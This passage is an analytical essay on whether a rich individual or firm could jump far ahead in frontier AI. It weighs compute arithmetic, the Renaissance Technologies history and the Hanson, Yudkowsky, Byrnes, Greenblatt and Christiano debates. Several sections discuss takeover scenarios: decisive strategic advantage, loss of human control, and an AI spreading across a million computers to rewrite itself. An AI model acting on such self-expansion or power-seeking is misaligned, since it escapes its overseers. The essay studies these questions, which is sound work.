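# Could a private fortune or a single firm jump ahead in building advanced AI?

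## What it would mean to jump ahead

A small number of developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Those systems, including any unreleased ones, make up the frontier of the field. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer, measured in months or as a ratio of the resources behind their systems. Leads at the frontier have usually been months long. Jumping ahead means gaining a much larger lead in a short time. Whether a very rich person or a single company could do this affects who would control advanced AI and whether anyone else could check their power.

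Discussions of this question often confuse three claims. The first is that a rich actor could enter the race by buying enough hardware and hiring enough people to train a system near the frontier. The Chinese investment fund High-Flyer did this when it founded the AI developer DeepSeek. The second, stronger claim is that such an actor could lead, meaning that it could have the best system in the world for a while. The third is that it could jump ahead, so that rivals would need years to catch up to where it already is. This claim is much stronger than the other two, and it is the one in serious dispute. Evidence that entry is possible does little to support it. Cheap entry may even count against it, because if a newcomer can get near the frontier by using methods that others have published, the next newcomer can too, and no developer's lead is secure.

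### What money buys

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithmic advances and data as the inputs that drive progress at the frontier. Compute means the computing operations used to train or run an AI system, and the hardware that supplies them. To work out what a fortune can do, it is more useful to divide the inputs slightly differently, into hardware, software and scientific knowledge. Software here means the code that trains and runs a model, and the data it works on. Scientific knowledge is the understanding of which designs and training methods work, and much of it is in the heads of a few hundred researchers.

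Money buys hardware directly, as long as somebody has chips and electricity to sell. It buys software fairly directly too, through engineers' salaries and data licenses, although a reputation for wealth can push up the price. In the late 1980s, the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek wanted a large public collection of English text, which ended up at a university instead of his employer, IBM. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that he decided against IBM because owners of good text would have charged such a rich company excessive sums.

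Knowledge is harder to buy, because paying for research doesn't guarantee a discovery. A rich actor can hire people who have made discoveries before and pay for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and validate new algorithms, and that developing some of them requires training large models. A large hardware budget therefore also pays, indirectly, for some discoveries.

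Developers seem to differ a lot in what they know. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares how much performance developers get from the same amount of training compute, and estimates that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficient. The Microsoft figure probably isn't a reliable measure of how much a secret method would help at the frontier, because the paper also found weak evidence that developers who concentrate on smaller models score higher. Still, every major developer in the comparison was more efficient than the small ones.

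### Effective compute, and how to turn a ratio into time

Effective compute combines hardware and methods in one measure. It is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A developer with 10 units of compute and methods three times as efficient as the standard has 30 units of effective compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic efficiency both by how far the compute needed for a fixed capability falls and by how far capability rises at fixed compute. The first measure gives the multiplier used to calculate effective compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this multiplier exactly. If training with a new method A′ on C/f(C) units of compute matches training with an old method A on C units, then f(C) is the new method's "compute-equivalent gain." When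 f(C) = 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute. The multiplier depends on C because some methods help more at large scale than at small. A secret technique might be worth 4-fold on a modest training run and 40-fold on an enormous one, so a developer's algorithmic lead can be measured only at a specified scale.

Compute also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the number of operations a dollar buys from the performance each operation yields. Adding a budget gives:

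effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

A private fortune can directly increase the dollars spent. Chip makers raise the operations per dollar for every customer, though a firm that designs its own chips may do better than the rest. Scientific knowledge improves algorithmic efficiency.

To express an advantage in years, one more number is necessary: the rate at which the rivals' effective compute grows. Suppose it grows g-fold a year, and the leader has F times as much as they have today. After t years the rivals have multiplied theirs by g^t, so they reach the leader's present position when g^t = F. Taking logarithms:

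t = ln F / ln g

At 20-fold growth a year, a firm with 20 times its rivals' compute and the same methods would be one year ahead. So would a firm with the same compute but methods 20 times as efficient. A firm with both would have a 400-fold advantage (20 × 20), which is a two-year lead.

The 20-fold rate is illustrative, and the true rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5-fold a year. For algorithms, *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives combined growth of 15-fold to 300-fold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in effective compute from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at more than 10-fold a year. It also compares two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 and GPT-4. Between them,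 training compute rose roughly 10,000-fold, and better pretraining algorithms added perhaps another 5-fold to 50-fold, for a total somewhere between 100,000-fold and a million-fold. Spread evenly over four years, that is 18-fold to 32-fold a year.

At the slow end are rivals who cannot afford any more hardware. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models developers on a fixed budget, whose effective compute grows anyway because chips and algorithms improve around them. It takes 2.8-fold a year as the contribution of algorithms alone, a doubling about every eight months. The formula then gives these times for rivals to reach the leader's present position:

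| Yearly growth in rivals' effective compute | 2-fold advantage | 10-fold advantage | 400-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (better algorithms, no extra compute) | 8 months | 27 months | 70 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | 31 months |
| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| 300-fold (the top of the range above) | 1.5 months | 5 months | 13 months |

Outspending everyone two to one gives a lead of about three months at the illustrative rate, which is far too short to count as jumping ahead. The same ratio gives a shorter lead when the field moves faster, so rapid progress does not by itself favour whoever is in front.

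By the time rivals reach the leader's current level, the leader will have advanced too. If everyone's effective compute grows at the same rate, a 400-fold advantage stays 400-fold and the lead stays at two years. The lead widens only if the leader's compute grows faster than its rivals'.

### Google and Renaissance Technologies

Google is the natural example of the hardware route. It owns data centres on a scale few organisations can match, designs its own AI chips, pays for both with revenue from its enormous advertising business, and already trains frontier models. If Google jumped ahead, much of its lead would probably come from spending more dollars and getting more operations per dollar.

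People who think knowledge matters more point to Renaissance Technologies, a firm on Long Island. It is the best-known quant fund manager, meaning its funds trade using mathematical models and computers. Its founder, Jim Simons, was a prize-winning geometer who had broken codes for the US government and chaired the mathematics department at Stony Brook University. He left academia in 1977 according to Teitelbaum (2007), *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*, or in 1978 according to Oster and Burton (2024), *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*. His first firm, Monemetrics, became Renaissance in 1982, and its main fund, Medallion, opened in 1988.

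By April 1989, Teitelbaum recounts, Medallion was about 30% below its peak, and Simons halted trading over the objections of the mathematician who ran it. Six months of rebuilding followed, and the fund gained 56% after fees in 1990. From 1988 to 2018 its yearly returns averaged 66% before fees, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, and about 39% after.

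The 66% could not have been a compounded return, though people sometimes quote it as one. Guo and Liu (2024) show in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* that at that rate the fund's original $20 million would have become $374 trillion by the end of 2020. Actual trading profits over the 31 years came to about $104 billion. Simons kept the fund near $10 billion and paid out the rest because he believed that trading with more money would lower the returns. Guo and Liu put the compounded return at 31.8% before fees. That is on the low side, since their method assumes that money paid out earned nothing afterwards, but they are right that compounding was limited. Renaissance had a large and lasting advantage in knowledge, but it could not turn each year's profit into a proportionally larger one the next.

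It did all this with very few people. The firm had about 30 employees in 1993, 148 at the end of 2000 and roughly 300 by 2016, of whom about 90 had doctorates, according to a Bloomberg feature that Fin24 reprinted. But its total processing power grew 50-fold between 1994 and 2000, and a former technology chief told Teitelbaum that decisions about computer power depended on need, not the budget.

Renaissance is a more relevant example than other rich firms with clever staff because it hired Robert Mercer and Peter Brown, who had worked on early language models at IBM. From 1972 Jelinek ran a group there that treated speech recognition as a problem in probability. Given a sound A, the group's program looked for the string of words W that maximized P(A|W) × P(W), the chance that those words would produce that sound times the chance that anyone would say those words at all. The group called its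 estimate of P(W) a "language model". The simplest version guessed each word from the two before it. Today's AI chat systems descend from the same idea, but they use far more of the preceding text and learn from far more data. In the late 1980s Mercer, Brown and their colleagues applied the method to translation, using the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament. One reviewer of their 1988 paper objected that "the crude force of computers is not science".

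In 1993 Mercer and Brown left IBM for Renaissance, which offered them 50% more pay. Jelinek counted at least ten members of his group who eventually went there, including the twin physicists Stephen and Vincent Della Pietra and the speech researcher Lalit Bahl. Mercer and Brown took over the firm's stock trading, which was losing money, and a colleague told Bloomberg that they needed four years to make it work. Simons gave them the time. They succeeded him as heads of the firm around 2010.

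A private fund once hired much of the strongest team in statistical language research for a modest pay rise and set it to predicting prices. Two of those researchers, Brown and Mercer, spoke about it in *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), at their first conference in two decades. They had lost all contact with language research. Brown learned how good machine translation had become from his daughter, who was using Google Translate at work. He and Mercer had expected progress to come from subtler statistical models, but they found that Google was getting its results from simple word-sequence models and enormous amounts of text. "That's really the crude force of computers," Brown said. The episode counts against the assumption that a secluded group of brilliant people will stay ahead of a large open field, though one episode doesn't settle whether money or ideas matter more.

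### Why a private lead matters for risk

Renaissance was secretive because its profits depended on it. Once other traders find a pattern in prices, their trading removes it. Brown reported that the firm's own ten-year-old systems had slowly stopped working, and he thought this was why. Medallion stopped accepting new outside money in 1993, and by 2005 Renaissance had removed the fund's last outside investors. According to the firm's July 2026 regulatory filing, no part of Medallion is independently valued, compared with 99% for the funds that take outside money (Bawa 2026, *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC Their Employee Funds Are Zero Percent*). None of this is improper, and regulators who examined the firm after the Madoff fraud came to light in 2008 found nothing, by Simons's account. But an AI developer that likewise used its own money, employed few people and sold no product would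 have to explain itself to very few people.

How much a lead matters depends on what advanced AI can do. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe one school of thought on which it would matter enormously. On this view, AI systems will eventually do most AI research, progress will compound, and even a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. The leader could then develop weapons and defences that give it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower all rivals. Proponents mostly have states in mind. A private owner has no army and lives under some government's laws, so it would be harder to turn a technical lead into that kind of power. If the owner did so, neither voters nor a legislature would have authorised that power.

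A second school of thought in the same survey expects people to lose control of such systems altogether. Secrecy is dangerous here for a different reason, because no outside reviewer would catch a flaw that the owner's staff missed. However, a developer with a two-year lead has time to stop and test, while one with a two-month lead may feel it doesn't, though the owner would decide whether to stop. A third school doubts that AI will overturn the balance of power at all, and on that view the main danger of a private lead is an extreme concentration of wealth.

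The two routes also differ in how easily a government could notice them, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a better algorithm. *The Closing Window* warns that as training becomes more efficient, developers could build dangerous systems on small clusters of chips that no government monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, governments probably could not oversee AI development through compute. The same trend would make it cheaper for others to repeat the work, if they learned how.

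## The case that a rich firm or individual could jump ahead

Arguments that a private actor could jump ahead rest on either scale or insight. The scale argument is that a rich enough firm or individual could build powerful AI before anyone else could afford to. The insight argument is that someone could find a method so much better than the usual ones that the amount of hardware would hardly matter. Supporters sometimes use both, but a method that made hardware unimportant would also make a fortune less useful.

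### Buying the first human-level AI

The economist James Miller made the scale argument in *Billion Dollar Bots*, a blog post of November 22, 2008. The post contributed to a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI might suddenly become far more capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Miller's "bots" are whole-brain emulations, computer copies of human brains that think as the originals do, but his reasoning would also apply to most other kinds of human-level AI.

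Better hardware can make up for worse software, so a crude program might work years before an efficient one if somebody runs it on enough machines. The first bot might therefore need hardware worth billions of dollars, and it would lose money. Miller thought many firms and rich individuals would accept a large loss for the enormous prestige and certain place in the history books that its makers would get. A billionaire who wants that prestige can start as soon as a bot is possible, rather than waiting until it earns more than it costs, as an ordinary investor must.

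Miller also suggested that a group could get more computing for its money by renting other people's machines at off-peak times than by buying its own. If a group with $300 million to spend on hardware needed only 1,000 hours of computing to prove that it had made a bot, it could rent roughly $3 billion of hardware for those hours instead of buying a $300 million computer.

The group's $300 million would be enough to rent the $3 billion computer for 1,000 hours. If the hardware lasts three years, or 26,280 hours, the rental uses 3.8% of its life, worth about $114 million. That leaves $186 million for electricity, staff and the owner's profit. Renting gives the group less computing in total, since a $300 million computer of its own would do 2.6 times as much work over three years. But the group would finish in about six weeks what would take its own computer nearly 14 months. This saves about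 a year, which is an advantage only over rivals who haven't thought of renting. The owner must also have idle machines, which is unlikely if it trains AI systems itself.

The winner would also gain little. Miller guessed that the first bot might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. A thousand hours of computing would then produce 100 hours of thought, at $3 million per hour of thought. If computing costs halved every two years, that price would take about 33 years to fall to $30.

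Miller expected governments to take over during those years. Once everyone could see that cheap bots were coming, states would spend trillions of dollars on them, and the American and Chinese militaries might each take huge risks with safety to win. Hanson replied in a comment that Miller assumed people would think they were in a total war, and that there need not be a race at all. The rich individual in Miller's story leads only until actors with thousands of times the money join in. The story therefore supports the claim that a private actor could be first, but gives little reason to expect one to stay years ahead.

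### The case for Google

Phil Goetz named Google as the winner in *I know when the Singularity will occur*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on September 6, 2013. "Singularity" here means the moment when an AI begins rewriting its own code and quickly becomes much more intelligent than people. The title is partly a joke, since Goetz claimed to know only the time of day, which he put between midnight and 5 a.m. Pacific time, when Google's servers were least busy.

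Goetz wrote that Google had already won. It had the most computing capacity in the world and the most experience spreading one job over many machines. It also employed the most people who could work on AI and held the most data, including the largest library of scanned books. Anyone given a billion dollars that day to start a rival would still be 15 years and $299 billion behind.

Further down, Goetz admitted that he did not believe all of this. He did think Google was more likely to win than any other single candidate, though a reader pointed out that this could still leave it unlikely to win. He argued more seriously that the first human-level AI would probably come from a very large investment, as other very ambitious firsts had, such as the moon landing and the human genome sequence. A very clever person could have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and read the genome alone, but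 nobody did. Goetz suspected that spending on a first AI follows a power law, in which a few giant projects account for most of the probability. Scenarios with large companies would then deserve more weight than those with lone hackers, however many hackers there are.

Two examples are not many, and both were mainly government programmes. They are decent evidence that the first version of something ambitious is expensive, but weak evidence about whether a private company will pay for it or how far behind everyone else will be. The 15-year figure has already proved wrong. OpenAI began in 2015, two years after the post, with pledges of about a billion dollars, and by 2023 it had the leading language model.

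Goetz also argued that an AI built by Google would grow more slowly after its creation than one built in a basement, which weakens the case for a jump. An AI can become more capable by getting more computers or by redesigning its own algorithms. Goetz thought redesign would be very hard at first, because the AI would be about as smart as an average person and would have to outdo its builders, who were among the best AI researchers alive. Getting more computers is easier, if more are available. A program that reached human level on one desktop machine could spread to a million others, become much smarter by brute force, and only then redesign itself.

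Google would try to build its AI as soon as its whole stock of servers was just large enough, and Goetz estimated that this stock was within a factor of 10 to 100 of all the computing power on Earth. Google's AI could therefore expand 100-fold at most, while the desktop program could expand a million-fold. If effective compute across the field grows 20-fold a year, the first expansion equals about 18 months of ordinary progress and the second about four and a half years.

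A reader who wrote software at Google disagreed with nearly all of it. The reader said that Google's servers already did plenty of work when traffic was light, and that an AI team would have a huge allocation of its own around the clock. The reader's main objection was that a giant AI could search for a small, efficient version of itself. It would probably find one before any independent team did, because it would have help from Google's computers and researchers, so a Google AI ought to make an explosion of capability more likely.

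Goetz answered that it is far harder to make a program run on fewer machines than to run it on more. Engineers routinely scale up large websites, but a fundamentally more efficient algorithm appears only about once a decade. Google's AI would have to spend a long time reducing the number of machines it needs before it reached the point where the basement AI started. He conceded that the explosion might come earlier this way, but thought somebody would have more warning.

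Later evidence favours the software writer, and Goetz's reason for expecting slow growth looks weak. Even on low recent estimates, algorithmic efficiency roughly triples every year, so researchers have been finding large savings far more often than once a decade. A firm with more compute can also test more ideas. But some of the savings appear only at large scale, so this doesn't mean a giant model could shrink to fit a desktop computer.

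Another reader objected that the algorithm was the hard part. Google's computers might let a finished AI take off in a day instead of a month, but they would not help much in inventing it. If that is right, whoever finds the algorithm is a bigger worry than Google.

### One idea that the others lack

Two days after Miller's post, Yudkowsky published *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), which describes three ways steady effort can produce sudden results. In a cascade, one advance makes a different one possible, as farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. A cycle is a process whose output feeds back into it. Yudkowsky defined insight, which matters most for a small group, as a piece of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems."

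His main example is Newton's calculus, one piece of abstract knowledge that made a huge set of problems solvable. He also imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five because it helps them survive, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. They keep collecting special cases until learning addition in general would bring them almost no benefit. A person who understands addition can handle all those cases and more.

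AI developers might differ in the same way. One might have hundreds of expensive tricks, each good for one kind of task, while another understands why the tricks work. Yudkowsky concluded that programmers with insights into intelligence "may acquire discontinuous advantages over others who lack those insights." He makes this point in one sentence of the post, without estimating how large the advantage would be.

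Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody can repeat Newton's invention of calculus to get one twice as powerful, and then one three times as powerful. This limits the argument, because an insight multiplies efficiency only once. If a secret method made training 1,000 times as efficient while rivals' effective compute grew 20-fold a year by other means, the rivals would reach the holder's starting position in about two years and four months. That would be a very large lead by the field's standards, but it would not grow by itself.

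The insight would produce a growing lead only if it started a cycle of AI improving AI. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. Fermi calculated that the average would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With layer 57 in place, the average reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for the intensity to double 14 times and grow about 16,000-fold. A team whose AI was only slightly better than its rivals' at improving AI might cross a similar threshold, if one exists.

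Readers of the post noticed a weakness in the comparison. Fermi used a theory to predict which layer would matter, and he tested it. Yudkowsky had no such theory for AI, so the story shows only that a threshold is possible. Hanson accepted part of the argument in his reply. He wrote that insights vary enormously in how many problems they help with and probably follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. He allowed that the large ones give a permanent advantage. Both agreed that a very broad insight would be worth a lot, but they disagreed about how likely one small group was to find and keep it.

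### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, made the most detailed recent version of the insight argument in 2025. He expects a small group to build superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, with little hardware and almost no warning. He knows this view is unpopular, and estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance think today's large language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks these models will never reach it because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet.

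Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he takes it to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout. The design must be fairly simple, because it fits in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also has to describe the rest of the body. Evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used the same design, unmodified, to invent farming, science and rockets. Scientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them does anything impressive. So there is at least one powerful learning algorithm that AI developers don't have.

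Byrnes then makes three guesses, and the small-group scenario depends on all of them:

- **Compute.** Training a human-level AI of this kind would take about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. For GPT-4 that figure was about 2 × 10^25 operations, which leaves 2 × 10^22.
- **Labour.** Once the approach does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with a well-known scenario called AI 2027, whose authors put the comparable work at millions of person-years.
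- **Time.** That last stretch would last two years at most, and possibly no time at all, if a single training run passed both points.

The compute guess implies a very small project. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost a few hundred thousand dollars in total. Each chip performs around 10^15 operations a second, so ten running at full speed would need 23 days for 2 × 10^22 operations, and in practice perhaps twice that. Byrnes's estimate of a couple of weeks is optimistic but close.

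The labour guess comes from a comparison with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so they become useful early, but Byrnes thinks they level off near what people already know. A system that starts from nothing has to reach human understanding on its own, and he expects that to take most of the work. The same learning method should then take it further with a little more training.

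Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely sit undiscovered for years and then suddenly work, which suggests that somebody would have found such a valuable idea by now. He lists a few exceptions, among them wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and perhaps the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. People were confused about it for decades, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a framework that looks simple in hindsight. These cases show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, though few of them had nearly as much money and staff as AI does now.

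### What private money and secrecy would add

If Byrnes is right about compute, a fortune gives no advantage in hardware, because tens of thousands of groups could afford the chips. But it could fund research that takes years to show results. Byrnes expects the new approach to attract little attention or money until it does things that language models can't, which may not happen until the work is nearly finished. Commercial investors have good reason to put their money elsewhere until then. A rich individual who believed in the idea could pay a few dozen researchers through ten years of failure, much as Simons waited for Brown and Mercer at Renaissance.

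Such an owner also doesn't have to persuade anyone. Hanson raised this problem in his debate with Yudkowsky, using an imaginary firm called UberTool. The firm spends millions of dollars on tools that help improve one another, and keeps the main improvements to itself. It continues until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in the plan would not act that way.

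Carl Shulman, another contributor, described a further problem that lenders would face. A firm borrowing money for a secret intelligence explosion could promise extremely high interest, but if it succeeded, its creditors could no longer use the courts to make it pay and would have to trust it to repay them. Self-funding avoids both problems, but it also removes the outside funders who might have noticed that the plan was bad.

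For a private group trying to jump ahead, secrecy matters more than money. Byrnes thinks researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results and code are doing the work that will lead to the new approach. A private group can read everything they publish and share nothing back. If it found the last missing piece, its lead would last until someone else found it or an employee leaked it, and then thousands of others could train the same thing cheaply. A lead is easier to keep when the method needs enormous data centres, because a rival who steals the method still has to build them. Byrnes thinks that even with excellent secrecy, a leading group that slowed down for safety would gain only months.

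### Weaker versions would probably come first

The main reply to Byrnes came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also takes fast progress seriously. Greenblatt argued that somebody will have a worse version of the new method before anyone has the complete one. Developers will combine that version with language models and sell the result, so it will become part of the existing trend, although it may make the trend steeper. The worse version will also need far more compute than the complete one. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with a much larger cluster will train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

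He also said that a simple idea can take a long time to perfect. A 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, but the field still needed many years to develop that idea into the present systems.

Greenblatt's estimate for AlphaZero used figures from AlphaGo Zero, a closely related system that learned the board game Go. Each tenfold increase in compute seems to have raised its play by two to four standard deviations of ability among human players. He estimates that going from a skilled human to far beyond the best one would take 30 to 300 times more compute, or between one and two years if compute grew 20-fold a year. But he expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top experts. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute, or about three and a half years. Neither pace is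 slow, but both would leave rivals some time to notice and respond.

Byrnes accepted a modified version of the Go comparison, in which language models are like the older Go programs, which played fairly well, and the new approach is like the self-taught program that overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that language models would then have automated much human work before the new approach arrived. Whoever found the missing idea would be competing with very capable AI and very rich companies.

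Another argument for gradual progress is that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful parts that AI developers could adopt one at a time. One answer is that people copying a finished design don't follow the order in which it developed. Someone who rebuilds a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece goes in, even though engineers improved the steam engine one step at a time. This is probably the best reason to keep some probability on Byrnes's scenario. It holds only if the parts have little value separately, but developers have strong incentives to find a use for them.

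Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long argued that AI progress will be gradual, acknowledged in a discussion with Ngo and colleagues that the Wright brothers built the first working aeroplane with very few people. But he said somebody had to make the aeroplane much better before it was important, and as that happened flying became more like an industry. He thought the need for so much improvement also explained why so few people had been working on it in the first place.

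If AI follows that pattern, a small private group could still have the idea first. But to profit from it early, the group would have to run an inefficient version on a very large cluster. Google already owns clusters of that size, while a secretive fund would have to rent one from a potential rival.

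## The case that no private group would get far ahead

A private group with a good idea and a rented cluster would get far ahead only if its rivals couldn't soon match it. Several economists and AI researchers think rivals could, because progress takes more small improvements and more kinds of expertise than one group can supply. They add that weaker systems would already have made the field rich, and that a promising rival can always borrow money.

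### Thousands of small improvements

Robin Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, the person he thought had come closest to running a real UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few people at the time understood computers as well as Engelbart did, yet the tools didn't make his team much more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

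In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He wrote that effective tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community". Yudkowsky instead blamed weak feedback, because the output of Engelbart's team was slow to become an input to its next round of work. A rich owner could have paid the team for longer, but could not have replaced the large community Hanson described.

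Hanson also listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the others. The gap is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors can find out what the others are doing. Unequal resources also widen it, so a private fortune could help a group get ahead. *How far can AI jump* uses the same idea to explain why humans got so far ahead of other species, because species share almost no useful information with one another. People share a great deal, but there are barriers between groups, such as incompatible approaches to the same technology, and one of these might separate a private group with an unusual method from its competitors.

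How far a group can get ahead by keeping improvements secret depends on how large each one is. Suppose effective compute grows 20-fold a year through about 300 separate improvements of 1% each. A group that kept 30 of these secret and learned the other 270 from everyone else would be 35% more efficient than its rivals, a lead of about five weeks. If the growth came instead from three improvements of 2.7-fold each, keeping one secret would give a lead of four months.

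Small improvements can still add up to a large lead if one group can start on them long before the others. This could happen in Hanson's own account of whole-brain emulations, where he expected developers to cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude quite easily before further savings became hard. A thousandfold saving is equivalent to more than two years of growth at 20-fold a year, even if it comes from many small steps. His argument therefore holds only if rivals reach the starting point at about the same time.

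In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson wrote, "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, quotes him in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). Hanson thought getting many details right mattered more than architecture, or a system's overall design. He also thought that learning consists of hundreds of separate abilities, and that a small project would struggle to pull ahead in all of them. Tomasik had found in his own machine-learning work that data mattered more than the algorithm, which would put a secretive fund without many users at a disadvantage. He thought Google's search engine was good largely because it had so many users that even rare queries and misspellings appeared in its logs.

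Part of this argument now looks wrong. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, picked up a wide range of skills just from predicting text, which Yudkowsky says refutes Hanson. He and Byrnes also point to human evolution, where fairly few new genes separated people from something like a chimpanzee. So a small change in design can bring many abilities at once.

It is much less clear that one developer could keep such a change to itself. OpenAI built GPT-3 on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Hanson seems to have been right that good methods spread, although wrong about how general one learning method could be.

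### Too many specialists for a small group

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technologies, made a related argument about expertise. As knowledge grows, nobody can keep up with all of it, so people specialise. A project that draws on many fields needs specialists in each, and a group below a certain size will lack some of them. It can hire them, but then it is no longer small. Sandberg concluded that a small group would find it very hard to get far ahead of everyone else in all areas.

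A group can use specialists' work without employing them all, by buying chips and software and reading published research. J. Storrs Hall, another writer on AI, argued that an AI trying to make itself a superpower on its own would have to outpace the whole world economy, and would do much better to specialise and sell its services. But a group's rivals can usually buy whatever it can, so trade helps a small group keep up but does little to put it ahead.

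The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a focused team might improve its own system so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. The rest of the world may have far more research capacity, he reasoned, but most of it isn't devoted to improving that team's system.

Tomasik replied that this depends on how much progress a given number of people can make. His example was Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. About 15 people worked on it for roughly four years, using tools that millions of others had developed. Watson shows that a focused team can do something nobody else has done, but it was a far smaller leap than the one to an AI that could dominate the world, and it still took about 60 person-years. Steven Byrnes thinks it would take at most 30 person-years to get from the first impressive results of brain-like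 AI to superintelligence. He could answer that IBM's engineers had the wrong method and that the right one would require much less work, but nobody can check that until the method is found.

Small groups also have advantages that Sandberg's argument leaves out. Tomasik noted that startups exist partly because they can innovate faster than large companies, which have to work around old software and habits. A group with good enough AI might not need to hire at all. If a human-level AI thought 10,000 times faster than a person, it might do the work of 10,000 engineers, and its owner could make copies. Tomasik considered this perhaps the best argument for a very fast transition. But he expected more than 10,000 human AI developers to exist by then, and any rich group near the frontier could also use such AIs.

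The argument from specialisation assumes that expert knowledge stays in people's heads. It holds up well for today's developers, who still compete for researchers, but AI that can learn any speciality would weaken it.

### Somebody would sell a worse version first

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano's argument starts from the commonsense idea that anyone who can build a cool thing now could probably have built a slightly less cool, but still pretty cool, version a little earlier. Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes relied on the same idea.

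In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano applied this argument to investment. Suppose a developer can raise $100 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend $50 billion on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because it would have earned six months of extremely high profits. Those profits would attract more money and researchers. A surprise entrant would then face a crowded field where others had already made the easy improvements.

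World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over some four-year period, which means growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year.

In an online chat about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he guessed that the total would eventually reach trillions. He said that it is hard to pull ahead once an industry invests hundreds of billions, but that it "could still happen".

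Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what to learn from AlphaGo, the program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo contained little new technology and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano answered that individual programmers had written the earlier Go programs, and that a large laboratory then put far more effort into the problem. He estimated the jump at only a few years of progress. That is still a large lead compared with the months-long leads at the frontier. A rich company did get far ahead of everyone else, but in a field where hardly anyone had spent money.

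Christiano allowed two exceptions that matter for a private fortune. If total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, he would expect something closer to Yudkowsky's picture. A new competitor could also overtake the industry by improving faster. Christiano bet that such a newcomer would first appear with a system slightly worse than the leader's, which would give the leader some warning. A company that needs customers would probably release a system that early, but a self-funded group that sells nothing could keep its work hidden until it was well ahead.

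### Thresholds

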